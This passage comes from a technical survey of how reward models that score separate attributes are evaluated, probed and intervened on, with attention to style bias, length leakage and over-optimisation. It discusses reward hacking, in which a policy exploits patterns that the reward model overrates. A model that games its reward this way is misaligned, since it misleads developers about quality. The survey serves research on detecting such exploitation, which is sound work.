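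So the case for attribute heads has to rest on the information they provide, not on accuracy. One advantage is their fixed scale. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, whereas the model that scored 94.1 gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. Written explanations reduced accuracy more. Models that learned to write out the annotators' reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1, while the same kind of model scored 90.0 when it learned to name only the winner.

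On Chat Hard, RewardBench partly measures agreement with GPT-4. NVIDIA's best model came within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the subsets where people had chosen the better response. Where GPT-4 had supplied the labels, NVIDIA's model trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, which Wang and colleagues suggest may explain the gap. ArmoRM learned at least five of its 19 attributes from GPT-4's ratings, which may also explain its large gain on Chat Hard.

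### Correctness plotted against verbosity

Many benchmark pairs take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can often pick the better one by style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write nearly all the responses in *RM-Bench*, both the better and the worse. For chat questions, they induced it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists.

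One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 54% chance that an annotator would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

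Easy accuracy is measured on pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on pairs in which both answers have the same style, and hard accuracy on pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
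| FsfairX 8B (ArmoRM's backbone) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Nemotron's accuracy falls 25 points from easy to hard pairs and Skywork's falls 42, so Nemotron, the attribute-based model, depended less on style. The attributes may not be the cause, because Nemotron is also over 40 times larger and was trained on different data. It is also unclear what Nemotron's accuracy measures. The paper describes comparing the score vectors of such models element by element, which does not make clear how five comparisons become one verdict. SOLAR's results show that a model can also score high on hard pairs because of the opposite bias, toward short or plain text.

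Liu and colleagues tested separation directly by plotting Nemotron's verbosity score for each response against its correctness score. If the two scores measured what they are named for, the short and long versions of right and wrong answers would fall into four separate quadrants.

| | Low correctness score | High correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| High verbosity score | Wrong, long | Right, long |
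| Low verbosity score | Wrong, short | Right, short |

Lengthening an answer should move it straight up in the plots, and correcting it should move it straight to the right. Correct and incorrect answers separated clearly only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code they overlapped heavily, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to distinguish correctness from other factors in those domains.

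In 284 of the 441 safety prompts, the right response is a refusal and the wrong one gives harmful information. HelpSteer2's correctness scale also rewards completing the task, so a refusal would not obviously score high on it. The correctness head may be responding to harmfulness or to general approval, which would be leakage that happens to help. Or the harmful answers may simply have been inaccurate, since an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model wrote them.

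The overlap in mathematics and code shows that the correctness head cannot detect many errors. Any reward model that must judge a proof or a program without working through it would probably share this lack of ability. Leakage from length would instead give the long version of an answer a higher correctness score than the short version. These domains are also a weak test for leakage. The correct chat answers averaged 40 tokens in short form and 351 in long form, but the code answers averaged 503 and 628.

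### Probing for each attribute

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's frozen internal states. If it succeeds, the states contain information about that label. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probes, one for harmlessness and one for each of HelpSteer's five attributes. Each probe is a single linear layer on the reward model's last internal state. It trains for one pass over about 10,000 to 15,000 rated responses, then predicts labels for about 1,000 others. The benchmark's easy version has two classes per attribute, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds a middle class.

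| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average, easy | Average, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM 8B (Llama 3.1) | 87.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 68.9 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 83.2 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.7 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
| FsfairX 8B | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no preference training | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
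| RM-Gemma 2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 | 44.4 |

The six attribute columns give accuracy on the easy version. Huo and colleagues conclude that training on preferences makes reward models represent the attributes better, and that no model does well on all six. Correctness was the hardest attribute to grade finely, as in RM-Bench. With three classes, no model got more than 52.3% right.

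ArmoRM and FsfairX have nearly identical rows because they share the same frozen internal states, and the probes use those states, not ArmoRM's heads. MRMBench therefore does not test whether ArmoRM's honesty and correctness heads measure those attributes. The 1.5-point gap between the two models on helpfulness is probably noise, so gaps of that size or smaller between other models are probably not meaningful either.

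The scores for the last model, RM-Gemma 2B, need a different explanation. They are within 0.2 points of an unrelated 3-billion-parameter reward model's scores on all six attributes, and eleven models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. The probes almost certainly predicted the most common label nearly every time. If so, always guessing that label gets 71.7% on helpfulness, more than ArmoRM's 67.5%. ArmoRM's lower score doesn't necessarily mean its states are less informative than a constant guess, because Huo and colleagues partly balanced the classes in the training data, which lowers a probe's accuracy on an imbalanced test set. But the averages are hard to interpret. Preference training clearly helped only on harmlessness, where constant guessing gets only about 54.5%.

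Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is available, because the reward is a separate linear function of the same states and may not depend on it. Huo and colleagues measure how far a response's internal state lies from the typical states for each attribute, and treat a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that attribute. This does not follow, because the distance depends only on the state and not on the weights that turn it into a reward.

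### Changing one attribute of a response

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) edits text to test what affects the reward. The method starts with a pair of responses and the reward model's preference between them, then takes two steps for each of 15 attributes, including correctness, verbosity, harmlessness and assertiveness.

1. GPT-4o lists the words in a response that bear on the attribute.
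2. GPT-4o rewrites the response around those words, making the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better.

An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference, which shows that the attribute mattered to the original preference, and a semifactual if it doesn't. Counting flips over many pairs gives a flip rate for each attribute. In 69% of pairs from short dialogues about harmless behaviour, each response had at least one edit that flipped the preference. The figure was only 33% for HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer and a small edit changes little of the text.

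The experiments covered three small reward models, two of which have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. In one example, these two both preferred a response that declined to give out private details about the owner of a phone number, so both would get this item right on a benchmark. Edits that made the answer less polite or less assertive flipped the first model's preference. Of the five edits that lowered the second model's reward most, only those affecting sensitive information and informativeness flipped its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference has the more trustworthy basis. However, the flip rate also depends on the original gap in reward between the two responses, and a model with small gaps will flip for almost any edit.

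The edits revealed a fault that no one had designed a test for: the reward occasionally went up when GPT-4o made a reply ruder by inserting "the hell" into a phrase such as "What do you mean?". The team collected 110 such pairs. The smallest models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of them, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then seventh on RewardBench, preferred it in 15%.

An edit does not always make the intended change. When GPT-4o was asked to improve the "sensitivity" of a response about betting on dog fights, it added advice on spotting a winning dog. The study also tested only single-score reward models. The method would be more informative for an attribute-based model, because an experimenter could insert one false statement and check that the correctness score falls while the verbosity score stays the same.

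### Responses that are not in any test set

The evidence is mixed on whether reward models with higher benchmark scores train better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models between RewardBench score and the quality of the policies they trained. Using four reward models and several tasks, Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.21 for RewardBench and 0.55 for RM-Bench, neither significantly different from zero. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation for RewardBench 2.

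Huo and colleagues found 0.34 for RewardBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.89 for their own probes. Their ten reward models differed only in size and in how much preference data they were trained on. More data would probably raise both probe accuracy and policy quality, so the 0.89 does not show that representing an attribute well causes a policy to improve on it.

The same team also tried to catch unfamiliar responses during PPO training by discarding every sampled response whose internal state lay far from the typical states for all six attributes. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model. Ordinary PPO won 57.3%, and PPO with the same number of responses discarded at random won 54.3%. The reward seems to be less reliable on responses far from the typical states, whatever that distance measures about the attributes.

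A fixed test set cannot contain the responses that a policy will find by searching for high rewards. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses contain a pattern that the reward model overrates so much that these responses outscore all others. About 2% of randomly drawn pairs would include such a response, so this would lower accuracy by at most about two points, less than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. Best-of-64 sampling would select a response with the pattern on 47% of prompts, and best-of-256 on 92%. If the pattern works by raising the correctness score, the gain will appear in the breakdown as correctness.

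## Experiments that change the reward model's weights and components

Interventions alter a reward model's weights or components to see how its preferences change, whereas held-out comparisons test the model unaltered. Several intervention experiments use models whose components were not named during training. Researchers label these components after finding them, so each label is a guess that an intervention can test.

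### Experts learned from comparisons alone

ArmoRM's heads get their meanings from attribute ratings. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, asked whether heads can learn distinct meanings from ordinary comparisons. They froze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and attached several linear heads, called experts, to its internal state. A gating network, called the router, weights the experts for each prompt, as in ArmoRM.

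The training loss treats each expert as a separate judge. Let π_k be the weight of expert k and Δ_k the amount by which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The loss is

−log(π_1·sigmoid(Δ_1) + … + π_K·sigmoid(Δ_K)).

The usual Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward would push every expert towards the chosen response in proportion to its weight. Here the push on expert k also depends on sigmoid(Δ_k)·(1 − sigmoid(Δ_k)), which is 0.25 for an expert that rates the two responses equally and 0.02 for one that gives the rejected response a 98% chance of being better. An expert that strongly favours the rejected response therefore changes little, which allows the experts to differ.

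In practice the experts still came out much alike, and the router gave them nearly equal weights. The team therefore added three penalties to the loss:

- Local sparsity penalises the entropy of the weights on each prompt, so the router relies on few experts at a time.
- Global balance penalises low entropy in the average weights over a batch, so the router does not send every prompt to the same expert.
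- Expert diversity penalises the squared correlation between the score differences of each pair of experts.

They call the result a sparse mixture of experts. They tested it on comparisons from Reddit question forums, which they sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction so that the right grouping was known. The model had five experts and never received these labels. After training, they gave each expert the most common label among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that carry its label. Its specialisation is its accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category.

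| Model | Accuracy | Entropy of weights (0 to 1) | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7 | | | | |
| Mixture without penalties | 72.9 | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8 | −0.4 |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2 | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8 | 5.6 |

Academic prompts make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with no preference for any topic could reach a purity of about 41%. Both mixtures are above that, the sparse one well above. But purity depends only on an expert's top 50 prompts. In a set of single training runs with different penalty strengths, the highest purity, 92.0, came from a model whose router sent nearly all prompts to one expert and whose specialisation was only 1.4. A model without penalties in the same set reached 74.4, so individual runs can differ considerably from the average of 60.8.

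The penalties lower accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the plain mixture, but by only half a point compared with a single head. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to academic and professional prompts, where the most accurate expert often does not get the most weight. Their detailed results for one run support this. The expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on academic prompts (69.5%), professional prompts (68.8%) and fiction (68.3%), while the two experts labelled "academic" got 65.8% and 67.6% on academic prompts. The labels describe where the router sends a prompt, and a specialised expert is more accurate than the average of the other experts but not necessarily more accurate than the best of them.

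On a larger and more varied preference dataset, with 20 experts, the loss in accuracy fell to 1.0 point (83.8% against 84.8%), and specialisation rose to 15.1, compared with 0.1 without penalties. A language model described each expert from its top 20 prompts. One description was of a request to solve a competitive mathematics problem, and three others concerned harmful or illegal requests. Another language model judged whether new prompts fitted each description. These judgments correlated with the router's weights at 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the plain mixture, so the descriptions capture some of the router's behaviour but miss much of it.

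### Moving the router's weights

The same team tested whether an expert's label predicts the effect of raising that expert's weight. They used Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset in which the better response depends on the requested attribute, such as clarity or creativity. They trained ten experts on prompts that included a description of the desired attribute, then removed the description at test time. For each attribute, they picked the expert whose top 100 prompts most often asked for it. They set that expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and scaled down the other experts' weights.

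The test starts from the decisions the model makes without that expert. The desired flip rate is the share of wrong decisions that become right once the expert has its new weight, and the undesired flip rate is the share of right decisions that become wrong. Both rates matter because random guessing would flip half of the wrong decisions and half of the right ones. The sparse mixture's desired flip rate was 4.2 points higher on average than the best alternative's and passed 60% at a weight of 1, while its undesired rate stayed low. At that weight the other experts have no influence, so the chosen expert alone was right on more than 60% of the comparisons that the rest of the model got wrong.

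Randomly chosen experts also changed many preferences. When experts differ strongly, almost any of them can overturn a decision, so the 60% partly reflects that difference. Choosing experts by their labels raised the rate of desired outcomes further, and only this extra gain is evidence for the labels. The training prompts spelled out each attribute, which gave the router an unusually clean signal.

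A harder test used the 20-expert model, which had never seen these attribute descriptions. The team froze its experts and trained only the router on 50 comparisons, separately for each of seven attributes. They adapted other models in a similar way, including HyRe, an ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights, and SARM, which scores discovered features.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
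|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3 | 72.1 | +25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8 | 64.1 | +15.3 |
| Mixture without penalties | 43.9 | 53.5 | +9.6 |
| HyRe | 43.5 | 49.5 | +6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2 | 42.9 | +0.6 |

For an attribute such as humour, the desired response is often the one that ordinary raters reject, so accuracy below 50% at the start does not mean the model is broken. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 80.6% on humour, but only from 78.9% to 83.6% on factual accuracy, which ordinary raters already reward.

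Diversity helps here because, with positive weights, response B can never beat response A if every expert scores A higher. The plain mixture's experts mostly agreed, so adjusting their weights could reverse few decisions. The sparse mixture's experts were almost uncorrelated, and some already tended to favor responses that fit the new attribute.

The 50 examples express a preference for an attribute, not the taste of a particular person, although Wang and colleagues present this as personalisation. A separate test simulated five users, each defined by weights on ten existing reward models. The sparse mixture gained 2.5 points and reached 94.1%, while the plain mixture lost 0.7. HyRe finished only 0.4 points behind the sparse mixture, at 93.7%, with hardly any adaptation. Results also depended on the training data. After training on comparisons from LMArena, the sparse mixture gained 21.8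 points on the seven attributes and the plain mixture gained 16.4, but HyRe ended slightly ahead of both, at 80.0% against 79.2% for the sparse mixture.

### Which expert decided

The router's weights, which are the same for both responses, show which experts could matter for a comparison, but not which response any of them favours, or by how much. Suppose two experts judge answers A and B to a cooking question:

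| Expert | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking expert | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.08 |
| Humour expert | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Reward | | 1.20 | 0.98 | +0.22 |

The cooking expert has four times the weight of the humour expert, yet it slightly prefers B. A wins because of the humour expert.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by the same team, therefore introduces CoCo (contribution contrast), which ranks comparisons by the size of an expert's contribution, its weight times the difference between its scores for the two responses. For each expert, a language model is shown the ten pairs with the largest contributions and which response the expert favoured, and it describes the pattern. The old method gave an expert trained on Reddit data a description such as "asks for legal advice or information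 about rights and laws". CoCo produces descriptions such as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", which also cover the kind of response the expert favours.

The team used a single model trained on Reddit comparisons and selected each expert's most typical pairs in three ways. They then measured how often the expert and the full model preferred the same response, and how often removing the expert reversed the model's decision.

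| Pairs selected by | Expert agrees with full model | Removal reverses decision | Expert's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Difference in score | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

Some of the rise in agreement is arithmetic, because a pair ranks high under CoCo when one term of the sum is large, and a large term tends to determine the sign of the total. Agreement can also be high because the experts are near copies of each other, as happened when the team trained a model without any of the penalties. Its experts agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time, and removing one reversed only 0.02% of decisions.

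Removing an expert can reverse a decision only if the expert supported it, since removing one that opposed it widens the winning response's lead. In the CoCo row, about 8.5% of the decisions that an expert supported depended on it (7.9 out of 93.4). In the rest, the same response would have won without it. This is true even for the pairs in which the expert's contribution was largest. An expert's contribution can therefore accurately describe how the reward added up but poorly predict the effect of removing that expert.

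The removal figure was also unstable, at 0.06% with 10 experts, 7.9% with 20 and 0.5% with 30. On the larger preference dataset, it averaged 1.3% over five training runs. Training mattered more than the selection method. CoCo applies the three penalties to contributions instead of router weights. When Wang and colleagues used contributions to select pairs from a model with penalties on the router weights, agreement dropped to 64.5% and reversals to 0.16%.

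Developers looking for reward hacking may find the descriptions more useful than the agreement rates. On the larger dataset, one expert favoured "Broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following". Two others favoured long conversational replies and generic textbook-style text. These preferences are worth investigating because a policy might exploit them, but each description rests on ten pairs and a language model's summary. The correlation between the descriptions and the experts' behaviour on new pairs was 0.36 on this dataset and 0.42 on Reddit. Three of the 20 experts received identical descriptions.

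### Fixed weights on discovered features

SARM takes its components from a language model's internal states. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained a sparse autoencoder on 50 million text sequences. Where WIMHF's autoencoder works on text embeddings, this one takes the model's state halfway through its layers, at the end of a sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The researchers then discarded the upper half of the language model and attached a linear head to the features:

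r = w_1·z_1 + … + w_M·z_M,

where z_i is the activation of feature i. The weights w_i are the same for every prompt. They trained the head, along with the remaining layers of the language model, on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

This is a strict bottleneck with tens of thousands of channels. The researchers froze the autoencoder during this stage but kept training the layers beneath it on preferences, so a feature could come to respond to something other than what it had represented in ordinary text. GPT-4o named the features afterwards from texts that activated them, so the names at least describe the finished model, but they fit unevenly. For example, a feature that GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations was active on a warning against requesting sensitive information by email, but also on a routine offer to answer further questions.

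To test whether they could control the reward model, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with the better responses to RM-Bench's safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. When they then scored the responses in RewardBench 2, rewards for correct responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other responses barely changed.

Part of this result follows from algebra, because multiplying a feature's weight by a constant changes the reward only where the feature is active, and increasing a positive weight must raise the reward there. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active, and it suggests that the feature generalises from one safety benchmark to another. The team plotted the shift in rewards, but the plot does not show how many rankings changed. The better response to most of RM-Bench's safety prompts is a refusal,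 so a feature that detects refusals could produce the same shift. In that case, a higher weight would also raise the reward for needless refusals.

Published comparisons of SARM's accuracy with that of other reward models conflict. On RewardBench 2, Zhang and colleagues report 73.6 for their largest SARM model, against 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for Skywork's single-score 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the features helped. But when the sparse-mixture team trained SARM on the team's own data, SARM reached 75.7% on held-out comparisons, against 83.5% for a single head on the team's frozen reward model.

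The two set-ups differ in ways that favour each team's own model. Zhang and colleagues used 80,000 comparisons, and the sparse-mixture team used 36,000. The sparse-mixture team also started its single head and experts from a model that had already learned to predict preferences. Neither figure is enough to determine how much accuracy is lost by using a bottleneck of discovered features.

SARM adapted to new attributes even with fixed weights, and it gained more than the plain mixture did. However, adapting to the 50 examples for factual accuracy lowered SARM's accuracy on that attribute from 71.8% to 57.3%.

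### Swapping internal components

The experiments above change the last step of the reward, where scores or features are added up. Nadaf's block-swapping experiments with the *reward-lens* library intervene earlier, in the layers that produce the model's final internal state. A block's term in the reward did not predict the effect of swapping it.

The comparison covers the 64 blocks of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers with one attention block and one feed-forward block each. ArmoRM's rank correlation averages −0.03, with −0.28 on a helpfulness pair, 0.13 on a correctness pair and 0.08 on a safety pair.

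On the helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the largest term in Skywork's model, 5.6 reward units. Swapping the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.3 units, although the average gap between the two responses in helpfulness pairs was only 6.4. Early blocks feed into all the later ones, and Nadaf adds that other pathways can compensate for changes to a late block.

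An effect nearly five times the typical gap also suggests that the swap put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf acknowledges this risk, and the library includes a check for such states. The low correlation is evidence against interpreting the split causally, but the swap is also an imperfect measure of importance.

The evidence is also thin because the correlations come from one pair of responses per attribute, and only one of ArmoRM's three correlations differs significantly from zero. The library's tests for specific biases use even less data. The tone test used two pairs of responses and found that ArmoRM rewards a confident tone while Skywork's model penalises it. The length test used three pairs. Nadaf, the paper's only author, describes these built-in tests as diagnostic, not statistical.

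The results are also of limited use for studying ArmoRM's attributes. The library needs a single reward direction, the vector that turns the final state into a number, and for ArmoRM it defaults to the average of the 19 heads, without the gating network. ArmoRM never uses this unweighted average as its reward. The "correctness" pairs are RewardBench comparisons about correctness and do not test ArmoRM's correctness head.

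The library can also add a concept to the model's internal state and measure how the reward responds. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and helpfulness, by contrasting a model's internal states on pairs of texts. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction raised the reward of Skywork's model by 0.85 and ArmoRM's by 0.008. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward does not align with any single concept.

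The raw effects do not support this conclusion, because ArmoRM's rewards are on a much smaller scale. Relative to the average gap in helpfulness pairs, the two effects are similar, at 13% for Skywork's model and 10% for ArmoRM. The angles between the concepts and the reward direction are better evidence because they do not depend on scale. The cosine between the helpfulness and reward directions was 0.29 for Skywork's model and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

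The linear response in Skywork's model is also less informative than it seems. For all six concepts, the slope is about 2.9 times the cosine, as expected from adding a vector just before the reward head, where the response is linear by construction.

### Changing a named attribute

For a reward model with named attributes, the most direct experiment would change one attribute's weight or score and check whether preferences shift in the way its name implies. Changing the weight and changing the score test different things. In the earlier example of a short answer A and a long answer B, setting the verbosity weight to zero makes A win by 0.2, but length still inflates B's helpfulness score by 0.6. Correcting only that score cuts B's lead from 0.4 to 0.1. Making both changes lets A win by 0.5, the correct margin on the other two attributes.

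With a linear rule, one can calculate how changing a weight shifts the rewards without running an experiment. Experiments are needed to test whether the right comparisons flip. Raising the weight of correctness should reverse the model's preference when fact-checkers find the lower-scored answer more accurate, but it should not affect pairs that differ only in length. A test of the scores would replace the correctness head's predictions with the fact-checkers' ratings. If the model then agreed with human preferences more often, the head would be a noisy measure of correctness. If it agreed less often, the weight had probably been rewarding something else that the head's score reflected.

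Research on image classifiers has used such corrections for years. *Concept Bottleneck Models (2020)* found that the training method and the architecture affect how much correcting the scores improves a model's answers. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough (2025)* tests incorrect scores as well as correct ones, because a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to either. Many attribute reward models can bypass their scores because they are not strict bottlenecks.

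A short literature search found no experiment of this kind on ArmoRM, CB-RM or NVIDIA's attribute heads. Laguna and colleagues forced CB-RM's scores to fixed high and low values, but to decide which labels to collect. The closest to a direct test is ArmoRM's adaptation experiment. ArmoRM has heads for correctness, truthfulness and honesty, so 50 examples that favour factual accuracy should raise their weights and improve its judgments. But its accuracy on that attribute stayed at 81.7%, and its accuracy on scientific rigour stayed at 84.5%. Accuracy changed on only two of the seven attributes.

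One explanation is that ArmoRM's heads overlap so much that no positive weights on them would change many decisions. Another possibility is that the adaptation procedure omitted a step from ArmoRM's training that multiplied its rewards by about 100. Without that step, every head would have predicted close to 50% for every comparison, and the router would have had almost nothing to learn from. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, and ArmoRM also differed from the sparse mixture in its backbone and training data.

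*JudgeProfile* comes closer to testing named weights, but it uses language-model judges instead of reward models. Each of 21 judges compared responses on 87 attributes, one at a time. The researchers kept these judgments fixed and fitted new weights on them to match reference labels, separately for each of 17 datasets. Agreement with the labels on held-out comparisons rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding RM-Bench, where differences in style make the labels easy to predict, the average gain was 4.0 points.

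Fitting weights worked better than fine-tuning the judges on all four models tested when 256 labels per dataset were used, but fine-tuning worked better on three of them when all the labels were used. Listing six criteria in the judge's prompt was less accurate than fitting weights for the same six attributes on three of the four judges, and about as accurate on the other. For one judge, the list raised accuracy but moved the judge's implied weights further from the target. Naming a criterion in a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to set its weight.

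These weights were fit to labels, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer raises a weight by hand. It does show that disagreement between judges about an attribute would be an obstacle. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In more than a third of these cases, raising the weight of factual accuracy would therefore favor different responses depending on which judge supplied the accuracy score.

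*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* estimated how much more an attribute affected participants' ratings of AI responses when they said they valued it. When the study measured attributes with simple proxies computed from the text, the estimate was 0.00 (standard error 0.09). When it used profiles of how other participants perceived each AI model on the attribute, the estimate was 0.85 (standard error 0.23). Matching each priority with the profile of a different attribute brought the estimate close to zero again, which suggests that the link was specific to the attribute and not a general preference for better models. Setting a reward model's weights from users' stated priorities could therefore produce a useful reward or a useless one, depending on how the model measures each attribute.

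## Training language models against attribute scores

Finding out what a policy will write once training favours high attribute scores requires optimising against those scores, not just rescoring existing responses. The experiments that do this, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, are small by 2026 standards. Their policies have 0.8 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the evaluator is nearly always another reward model or a language-model judge.

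### Many narrow questions instead of one score

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model without training any attribute heads. They prompted an existing language model to score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 separate questions, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read or too long. They then used logistic regression on a set of comparisons between responses to learn fixed weights for these scores and for the response's length. This gives a Bradley–Terry model with only 14 parameters.

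To test for over-optimisation, the team followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a reward model trained on much more data as the gold model. The policy was Flan-T5-Large, a 780-million-parameter model from Google, optimised by best-of-N sampling with N up to 256. At N = 256, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 4.5. For each N, the team averaged the proxy and gold scores of the selected responses, and then computed the rank correlation between the two series. A value of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the proxy score did. In a separate test with proxies trained on the original preference data, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one.

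| Reward model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features, marks from GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, marks from Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Conventional, fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

On SHP, a dataset of replies to online posts, the conventional model's gold score bore almost no relation to its proxy score, while both compositional models stayed close to the gold model. The GPT-3.5 row covers only N up to 16, where proxy and gold scores have less opportunity to diverge, and its win rates come from a single trial. The Flan-T5-XL version's 1.6-point lead in win rate on SHP is smaller than the standard errors of the two win rates.

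In an extra experiment that kept only the general question about helpfulness, the Flan-T5-XL version still won 70.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. About 12 points of the full version's 15.4-point lead over the conventional model therefore came from prompting a pretrained model instead of fine-tuning one, and at most a few came from splitting the judgment into features. Six features did as well as fourteen (75.4% and 74.2%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points). Go and colleagues suspect that the conventional model had too little data. Much of the robustness probably also comes from fitting only 14 weights instead of fine-tuning a model, since so few weights leave little room to fit the quirks of a dataset.

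The fitted weights also depend on which model gives the scores. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.25 with GPT-3.5 and 0.04 with Flan-T5-XL, and readability has weights of 0.18 and −0.12. As selection grew stronger, scores for detail and for attention to the user's context rose faster than scores for readability, so a developer could see which attributes drove the reward up. But the same language model supplies both the reward and these attribute scores, so its errors affect both. GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score to an answer that called Lucifer the morning star "because it is the brightest star in the sky", although the name refers to Venus, a planet. A policy that produced more answers like this would raise its reward and its factuality score together.

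Later work has kept the prompted judge but often replaced the fixed list of questions with criteria written for each prompt.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) left the attribute scores alone and limited how far a policy may push each of them. Every component of a composite reward has a proxy point, the value beyond which raising it further lowers true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method as a baseline, describes how to find one. Developers train policies with PPO and no KL penalty, plot the gold score against the proxy score, repeat this several times and take the most conservative turning point. They then look for the policy that reaches the targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model. With t_i for the target of reward r_i, this means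 maximising

−KL(policy ‖ starting model) + μ_1·(average r_1 − t_1) + μ_2·(average r_2 − t_2) + …

Each multiplier μ_i rises while its reward is below target and falls while the reward is above it. The multipliers take the place of the weights divided by β, so the developer sets the targets and training determines the weights.

This can fail when attributes are correlated, because the shift in each attribute is given by Σw/β. Suppose correctness and verbosity scores have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the targets are rises of 1 and 0.4. Raising correctness by 1 also raises verbosity by 0.6, which is past its target. If multipliers cannot be negative, the one for verbosity stops at zero and verbosity stays too high. Meeting both targets exactly requires weights of 1.19 on correctness and −0.31 on verbosity when β = 1. In experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues, correlation between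 the component rewards also moved the proxy points.

The method uses the gold evaluator to locate the proxy points, so the evaluator can no longer serve as an independent check on the final policy. The original study combined several rule-based rewards, but the reimplementation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* constrains a single learned reward, so it does not test whether splitting the reward helps.

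### A separate head for length

ODIN removes length from the reward instead of limiting its effect. Its reward model has two heads, one for quality and one for length, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. A second loss term pushes the length score's correlation with the number of tokens towards 1 and the quality score's correlation towards 0. A third keeps the two heads' weight vectors orthogonal.

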